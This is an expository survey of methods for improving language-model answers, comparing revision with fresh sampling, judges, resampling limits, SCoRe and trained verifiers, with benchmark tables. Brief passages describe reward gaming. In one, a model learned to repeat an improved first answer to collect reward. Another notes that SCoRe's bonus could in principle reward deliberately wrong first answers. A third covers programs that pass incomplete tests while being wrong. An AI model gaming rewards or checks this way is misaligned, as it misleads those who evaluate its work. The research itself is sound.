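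After four cycles, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, had risen from 26.9% to 33.4%. Training directly on the references gave 26.4%, while training only on the revised answers, without the first answers and principles, gave 31.8%. Most of the gain therefore came without training on the steps of revision, which added another 1.6 points. The win rate had reached 35.6% after the third cycle before it dropped, and one of the other two models followed the same pattern. Results were similar when a judge that could see the reference replaced the count of shared words.

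A reference makes it harder for a judge's preferences to drift from one cycle to the next, but only in the qualities the comparison measures. A text can share words with a good answer and still be false. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the blog post that wrongly put Kinkaku-ji in Tokyo after its fourth cycle of this training.

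## When is it better to draw fresh answers or train the model to revise?

A judged revision requires a second answer and at least one comparison. With about the same compute, the generator could instead write a second answer without seeing the first, and the judge could choose between the two. Anyone with access to a model's parameters could also, for example, train the generator to revise well or train the verifier whose comments guide the revision.

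### A second answer from scratch

Suppose the generator answers a question twice, independently and with the same settings, and is right with probability *q* each time. The chance that only the second answer is right is *q*(1 − *q*), the same as the chance that only the first is right. Replacing the first answer with the second therefore helps as often as it harms on average, and a judge will raise accuracy if it picks the right answer more than half the time when exactly one of the two is right.

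The gain from drawing a second answer and having a judge choose between the two depends on how much the generator's answers to the same question vary. If the generator has a 60% chance of being right on every question, 48% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, and a judge that chooses correctly in 70% of those pairs raises accuracy from 60% to 69.6%. If the generator instead gets the same 60% of questions right every time and the rest wrong, no pair contains one right and one wrong answer, so the judge can't raise accuracy.

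A revision can also keep a mistake from the first answer. In the baker's problem, a first answer that adds the fifteen rolls gets 48 + 15 = 63. A model that rechecks this may confirm the sum but miss that it misread the question, whereas a fresh attempt has to read the question again. Suppose a fresh attempt is right 40% of the time, but revising a wrong answer fixes it only 10% of the time. Ten fresh attempts then include at least one right answer 99% of the time, compared with 77% for a first answer followed by nine revisions. The advantage shrinks if fresh attempts tend to repeat the same misreading, as they may on hard questions.

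### Ten answers and one judge

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, using a benchmark called JETTS. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion. Three of its eight datasets contain mathematics problems, three contain programming tasks, and two test instruction following.

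For the reranking task, each generator wrote ten answers to every question. One was its default answer, produced by taking the most probable next piece of text at every step, and the other nine involved some randomness. Most judges compared all 45 possible pairs, and the answer with the most wins was the judge's choice. The benchmark measures a judge's helpfulness as

(judge's accuracy − default accuracy) / (perfect judge's accuracy − default accuracy).

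If the default answers are right on 60% of questions and at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%, a judge whose choices are right on 64% gains 4 of the 20 possible percentage points, for a score of 0.2. A judge whose choices are right on only 58% scores −0.1, which is worse than having no judge.

For the refinement task, a judge criticised the default answer, the generator revised it using the criticism, and the process could repeat up to nine times. The judge then ranked all the versions. The score is the accuracy of the judge's top choice divided by the default accuracy or the reranking accuracy, whichever is higher. If refinement reaches 62% in the example above, it beats the default (62/60 = 1.03) but not reranking (62/64 = 0.97), so it scores 0.97. A score below 1 means a simpler method would have done better.

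A third task used the judge during writing, to choose which partial answers the generator should continue. It has the same scale as reranking.

| Judge, from best to worst at reranking | Refinement | Reranking | Choosing partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | – | 0.177 | 0.132 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.951 | 0.171 | 0.138 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | – | 0.095 | 0.072 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | – | 0.039 | 0.046 |
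| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.941 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.943 | 0.013 | 0.047 |
| OffsetBias 8B | – | −0.020 | 0.015 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | 0.966 | −0.079 | −0.083 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | 0.976 | −0.107 | −0.100 |
| Themis 8B | 0.996 | −0.149 | −0.021 |
| Random choice | – | −0.193 | −0.139 |

The small judges all beat random choice, so they had some skill. But random choice scores well below zero, because the nine extra answers were worse on average than the default one. Nearly all of an 8B judge's improvement over random choice went toward offsetting that deficit. Even the best 70B judge captured less than a fifth of the possible gain.

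The average results combine tasks on which judges performed very differently. Judges of every size helped with following instructions, but none reliably helped with code. In mathematics, a judge about a tenth of the generator's size made results worse on average. On the two mathematics sets where a program could count the final answers, taking the most common one was hard to beat. Only two of the 70B judges clearly did better, and only with relatively weak generators.

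Ordinary tests of judges had not shown how far small judges lag behind large ones. On the older benchmark RewardBench, Skywork-Critic 8B is only four percentage points less accurate than the 70B version. The answers in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can often pick the better one by its style. In JETTS, as in refinement, one generator writes all the candidates. Training for the exact task may matter more than size. A 7B model trained to rate steps of mathematical reasoning scored 0.195 at choosing partial answers, higher than any of the judges.

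### Why refinement scored below 1

None of the six judges that could write criticism made refinement meaningfully better than both the default answer and reranking on any dataset. The scoring slightly understates refinement, because it takes the lower of two ratios for each dataset and generator, which pulls the average below 1 even when the methods are equally good. That could explain Themis's score of 0.996, but probably not scores around 0.95.

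Themis also shows why a high refinement score doesn't necessarily mean a judge is good. It was the worst at reranking, so its reranking was easy to beat. A process that seldom changes the default answer will also score close to 1 anyway.

On every dataset, the best version in a series of revisions was less accurate than the best of ten separate answers. Some of that gap must come from having fewer versions to choose from, since the generators rarely revised nine times, but it is also consistent with revisions inheriting mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B revised most, though it usually revised either hardly at all or for all nine rounds. The judges still picked its initial answer more often than any single revision.

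Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 of the refinements and found two recurring faults in the judges' feedback. Judges praised wrong answers for being easy to follow, which gave the generator no reason to correct them. They also complained about minor style issues in correct answers, and the resulting revisions sometimes made those answers wrong. Refinement in JETTS therefore failed partly because the feedback was poor, and better-trained verifiers might give better feedback. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier.

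### Judging 29 solutions to a puzzle

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses separately produced solutions. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid. The system collects up to 29 solutions, 21 of them from GPT-5.2 and the rest from Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some solvers read the grids as text, some see them as pictures, and some write a program. Three GPT-5.2 judges then each read all the solutions together, with their reasoning, and name the best two.

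Land's system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in a test that ARC Prize, the benchmark's organiser, ran on unpublished tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time, solved 54.2%. Land also describes Gemini 3 Pro, at 54.0%, as a standalone model, but the paper's table lists that entry as a refinement system from Poetiq. Poetiq's system cost $30.57 per task, compared with $38.99 for Land's. The two systems used different models, so comparing them is not a fair test of refinement against separate solutions.

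In Land's records from the public puzzles, the judges' choices solved 127 of the 167 test grids, while guessing the two most common candidates would have solved 120. At least one candidate was right on 144 grids, so perfect choices would have solved 24 more than the most common candidates, and the judges solved 7 of those. The judges solved one more grid by combining parts of several wrong solutions.

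In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another wrong grid, and only one candidate was right. The judges found that the candidates differed only on what happens at the border, and used the two guesses to cover both readings. A program that must return a single answer can't cover both. On 17 other grids, the judges did not choose a correct candidate that was available, often because the test grid introduced something new. In one case, the examples showed water flowing downwards and the test added walls, but the judges chose the majority answer, which ignored the walls.

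Land tried having a model write a hint before solving the puzzle, an approach that resembles *Self-Refine*, but dropped it because it made the solutions too similar. That judgment is only an impression from development, as Land never compared separate and successive attempts on the same budget. In the public run, 11 of the 29 solvers still used revision, writing programs, running them and correcting them after seeing the output.

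### The limit on trying again

If a verifier can recognise a right answer, a generator could keep writing new answers until the verifier accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that the verifier's mistakes limit how accurate this method can be, however many attempts the generator makes.

Suppose that 30% of the programs a generator writes for a given problem are correct, and another 10% are wrong but pass the available tests. Three of every four passing programs are correct, so drawing programs until one passes gives a correct program 75% of the time. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt is still better.

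Stroebl and colleagues used two sets of programming tasks, with the original tests as the verifier and much more thorough tests to check which programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the original tests. For example, one task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a program that cut decimals down to whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Even with unlimited attempts, some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

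They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if wrong programs are penalized and returning nothing is allowed. If the penalty for accepting a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, an answer is worth accepting only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. Early attempts solve the easy problems, so later ones increasingly go to hard problems, where wrong programs that pass are more common. With this penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though computation was not penalized. At higher penalties, some models did best by making no attempts.

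The tests in this experiment accepted every correct program, but a language model used as a verifier seldom accepts every correct answer. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and the generator is right 30% of the time. Drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one raises accuracy to 55% if the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, but only to 32% if it rejects 17%. Both rejection rates were measured earlier for Qwen2.5 72B. A program that keeps revising until a judge approves can also gain little accuracy if the judge accepts most wrong answers.

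### Training the generator to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains one model both to answer and to revise. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. A program awards one point for a right answer, so training requires an answer key, but the trained model revises without one.

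Fine-tuning on examples of good revisions had failed in two ways. First, models trained only on successful repairs kept changing right answers to wrong ones, and when Kumar and colleagues added examples of right answers left alone, one version learned never to change its answers. Second, the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and practice on those didn't carry over well to the mistakes the trained model came to make. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts avoids the second problem, since the model practises on its own current mistakes. But the model can get as much reward by improving its first answer and repeating it as by learning to revise, and it soon learned to do that.

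SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model, so it can improve its score only by revising. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus of α times the change in correctness between the two. With α = 2, the second answer earns 3 points if it corrects a wrong answer, earns 1 if it keeps a right one, and loses 2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

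With this bonus, a wrong first answer followed by a correction earns 3 points in total, while two right answers earn only 2, including the point for the first. In principle, the model could learn to give wrong first answers so that it can correct them. There is little sign that it did, since on mathematics the first answers were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from MATH and for Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the changes.

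| Model and test | First answer | Revision | Helpful changes | Harmful changes | With a perfect judge | A judge helps if right on more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, MATH | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 57.2% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned on right and wrong answers, MATH | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| SCoRe, MATH | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 65.8% | 80.6% |
| Untrained, HumanEval | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
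| SCoRe, HumanEval | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 67.7% | 83.3% |

On MATH, SCoRe training cut the harm rate from 30% to 2% but raised the recovery rate only from 10% to 14.5%. The model mainly learned to keep correct answers, which a judge would otherwise do. Even a perfect judge choosing between the two answers from the model before training would have reached only 57.2% accuracy, lower than that of SCoRe's first answers.

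Once a model has been trained to revise, a judge can add little. On MATH, a perfect judge would gain another 1.4 points by undoing seven harmful changes. A judge would lower accuracy if it chose correctly on fewer than 29 of the 36 problems where only one of the two answers is right. On HumanEval, the trained model still makes five harmful changes. A judge could still be useful if it overruled the revision only when very confident, or if harmful changes were especially serious.

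Much of the improvement on MATH does not depend on revision. The same kind of training aimed only at first answers raised their accuracy to 61.8%. Learning to revise added another 2.6 points but required a second answer to every question. Revision also combined well with fresh answers when the total was fixed at 32 per problem. A majority vote over 32 separate answers gained 7.4 points, while a vote using 16 answers and a revision of each gained 10.5.

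### What followed SCoRe

Researchers still use SCoRe for comparison. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), for instance, retrained it on Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Some successors train the generator to check its answers as a separate skill from correcting them, so it also serves as the judge. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), *S²R* (2025) trains the two skills in a two-stage process. *ReVISE* (2025) trains a model to verify its own work.

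*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some trained models that frequently correct themselves end up less accurate than models that do so less. It suggests that the models that correct themselves more have learned to make changes whether or not anything is wrong. Counting corrections is therefore a poor way to judge such training.

This kind of revision takes a lot of computation when the reasoning is long, because the model has to read its entire first attempt before writing another. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) had to give SCoRe twice the usual length limit for this reason, and on easier mathematics sets the model still often reached the limit before finishing its rewrite. The paper proposes keeping the sound beginning of a solution and continuing from there.

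Training on revisions may also improve first answers. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports this for models that write code to reproduce a chart. In Kumar and colleagues' test, however, training aimed only at first answers did slightly better. Whether a model needs special training to revise also seems to depend on the model. Stav and colleagues found that several newer models gained from revision with only a prompt.

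### Training the verifier

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains the model that criticises the answers. This verifier either accepts a solution or rejects it with comments, and the generator revises after each rejection. This continues until the verifier accepts a solution or the program reaches its limit, usually 20 rounds.

With an answer key, a verifier can learn to recognise wrong answers, but not to explain what went wrong. The method gets explanations from a copy of the same model that is also shown a correct solution. This copy can act as a teacher because comparing a faulty solution with a correct one is easier than finding the fault unaided. The student copy sees only the problem and the faulty solution. It writes comments, and training moves its probabilities for each next piece of text in those comments closer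 to the teacher's. A separate reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without a reference solution.

The main tests used Qwen3 8B as both generator and verifier on about 300 mathematics problems. On the "hard" half, the generator had been right in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts, and on the "hardest" half it had never been right. The system solved 27.4% of the hard problems with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. With the trained verifier, it also solved 5.5% of the hardest problems. Training only on verdicts helped slightly, but fine-tuning on the teacher's written comments didn't help.

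The gains were larger on hard science questions. Accuracy on the hardest group was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with a trained one. Qwen3 235B, a model about 30 times as large, scored 8.0% with a single answer. The comparison is uneven because the small model could write up to 21 solutions and receive 20 reviews.

After training, a smaller verifier with 4 billion parameters also helped the 8B generator, which solved 26.4% of the hard mathematics problems, one point less than with the 8B verifier. This is better evidence for weak verifiers than JETTS, though all these models come from one family.

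### Verdicts that contradict their explanations

Some of the untrained verifier's comments would have misled the generator even though the verdict was right. One problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 5 satisfy a condition on divisibility. The generator answered 54, but the right answer is 48. The verifier rejected 54, then calculated the count as 54 itself and said the answer was correct. In a second problem, about a slow watch, it rejected a wrong answer and then defended each step that led to it. In a third, about cutting squares from a cake, it rejected the answer 6 and then said 6 was correct, although the right answer was 12.

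A program that used only the verdicts would have acted correctly in all three cases, but a generator that reads the comments has good reason to keep its wrong answer. Wu and Raghunathan tested how much the comments matter by replacing every verdict with the true one. On the hard problems, the untrained verifier's comments then added 5.2 points compared with telling the generator only that its solution appeared to be wrong. The trained verifier's comments added another 3.2 points.

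Training didn't remove all the contradictions. On the watch problem, the trained verifier marked the generator's figure of 140 hours as incorrect, then gave 140 hours as the correct figure.

### When revision beats fresh answers

Wu and Raghunathan also compared revision with separate answers, allowing the same number of solutions for each. For separate answers, the program returned one that the verifier accepted, or a random one if it accepted none. Revision did better with the original generator. The generator nearly always got these problems wrong, so more fresh attempts would mostly fail too, while the verifier's comments gave it new information. This explains the apparent conflict with JETTS. The verifier had also learned to write useful comments, although revision did better even with the untrained verifier.

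Separate answers beat revision with a third generator, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning on its first answers alone. Wu and Raghunathan explain that it had never learned to use comments. When they trained it further with the verifier's comments included, revision did better again. This training also raised the accuracy of its first answers on the hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, whereas more of the earlier training brought no gain. Fresh answers are therefore a better choice for a generator that can't use criticism, or whose attempts already vary enough to include a correct one.

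### Access, data and cost

| Option | Whose parameters must change | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Revision and a judge | Nobody's, or a small judge's | A labelled sample to count helpful and harmful changes |
| Fresh answers and a judge or vote | Nobody's | A labelled sample to test the judge, or final answers that a program can count |
| Training the generator | The generator's | Many questions whose answers a program can check |
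| Training the verifier | The verifier's | Many questions with reference solutions |

Someone who can use the generator only through a company's service can't train it as SCoRe requires, but can still train a separate verifier or judge. Without training data, the choice is between revising answers and drawing fresh ones, and a small labelled sample is enough to compare the two. If final answers are short, a majority vote is the first thing to try, because it needs no judge and most judges in JETTS couldn't beat it. A program that can check an answer completely, as with a formal proof, should replace the judge. Tests that check only part of an answer are still useful, but they limit how many attempts are worth making.

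The easiest way to compare the options is by the extra compute each uses per extra right answer, which is the added compute per question divided by the gain in accuracy. SCoRe gained 4.4 points on MATH, or about one extra right answer for every 23 revisions, and 12.2 points on HumanEval, or about one for every eight. In Tanveer's experiment, review by gpt-oss-20b used roughly 24,000 extra tokens per extra right answer. Training adds a fixed amount of compute, which was several times smaller for ART's small models than for fine-tuning the generator. This fixed amount matters less as the number of questions grows.

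By the same measure, Land's system was expensive. GPT-5.2 alone solved 52.9% of the unpublished puzzles at $1.90 each, so the system's extra 20 points cost about $185 per additional puzzle solved, though failed calls to the models inflated this figure. The judges took only 13% of the budget on the public puzzles, or about $39 for each of the eight grids they added to the number solved. The system also saved money by stopping early when its first eight candidates largely agreed, which happened on 37 of the 167 grids, and it got 36 of those right.
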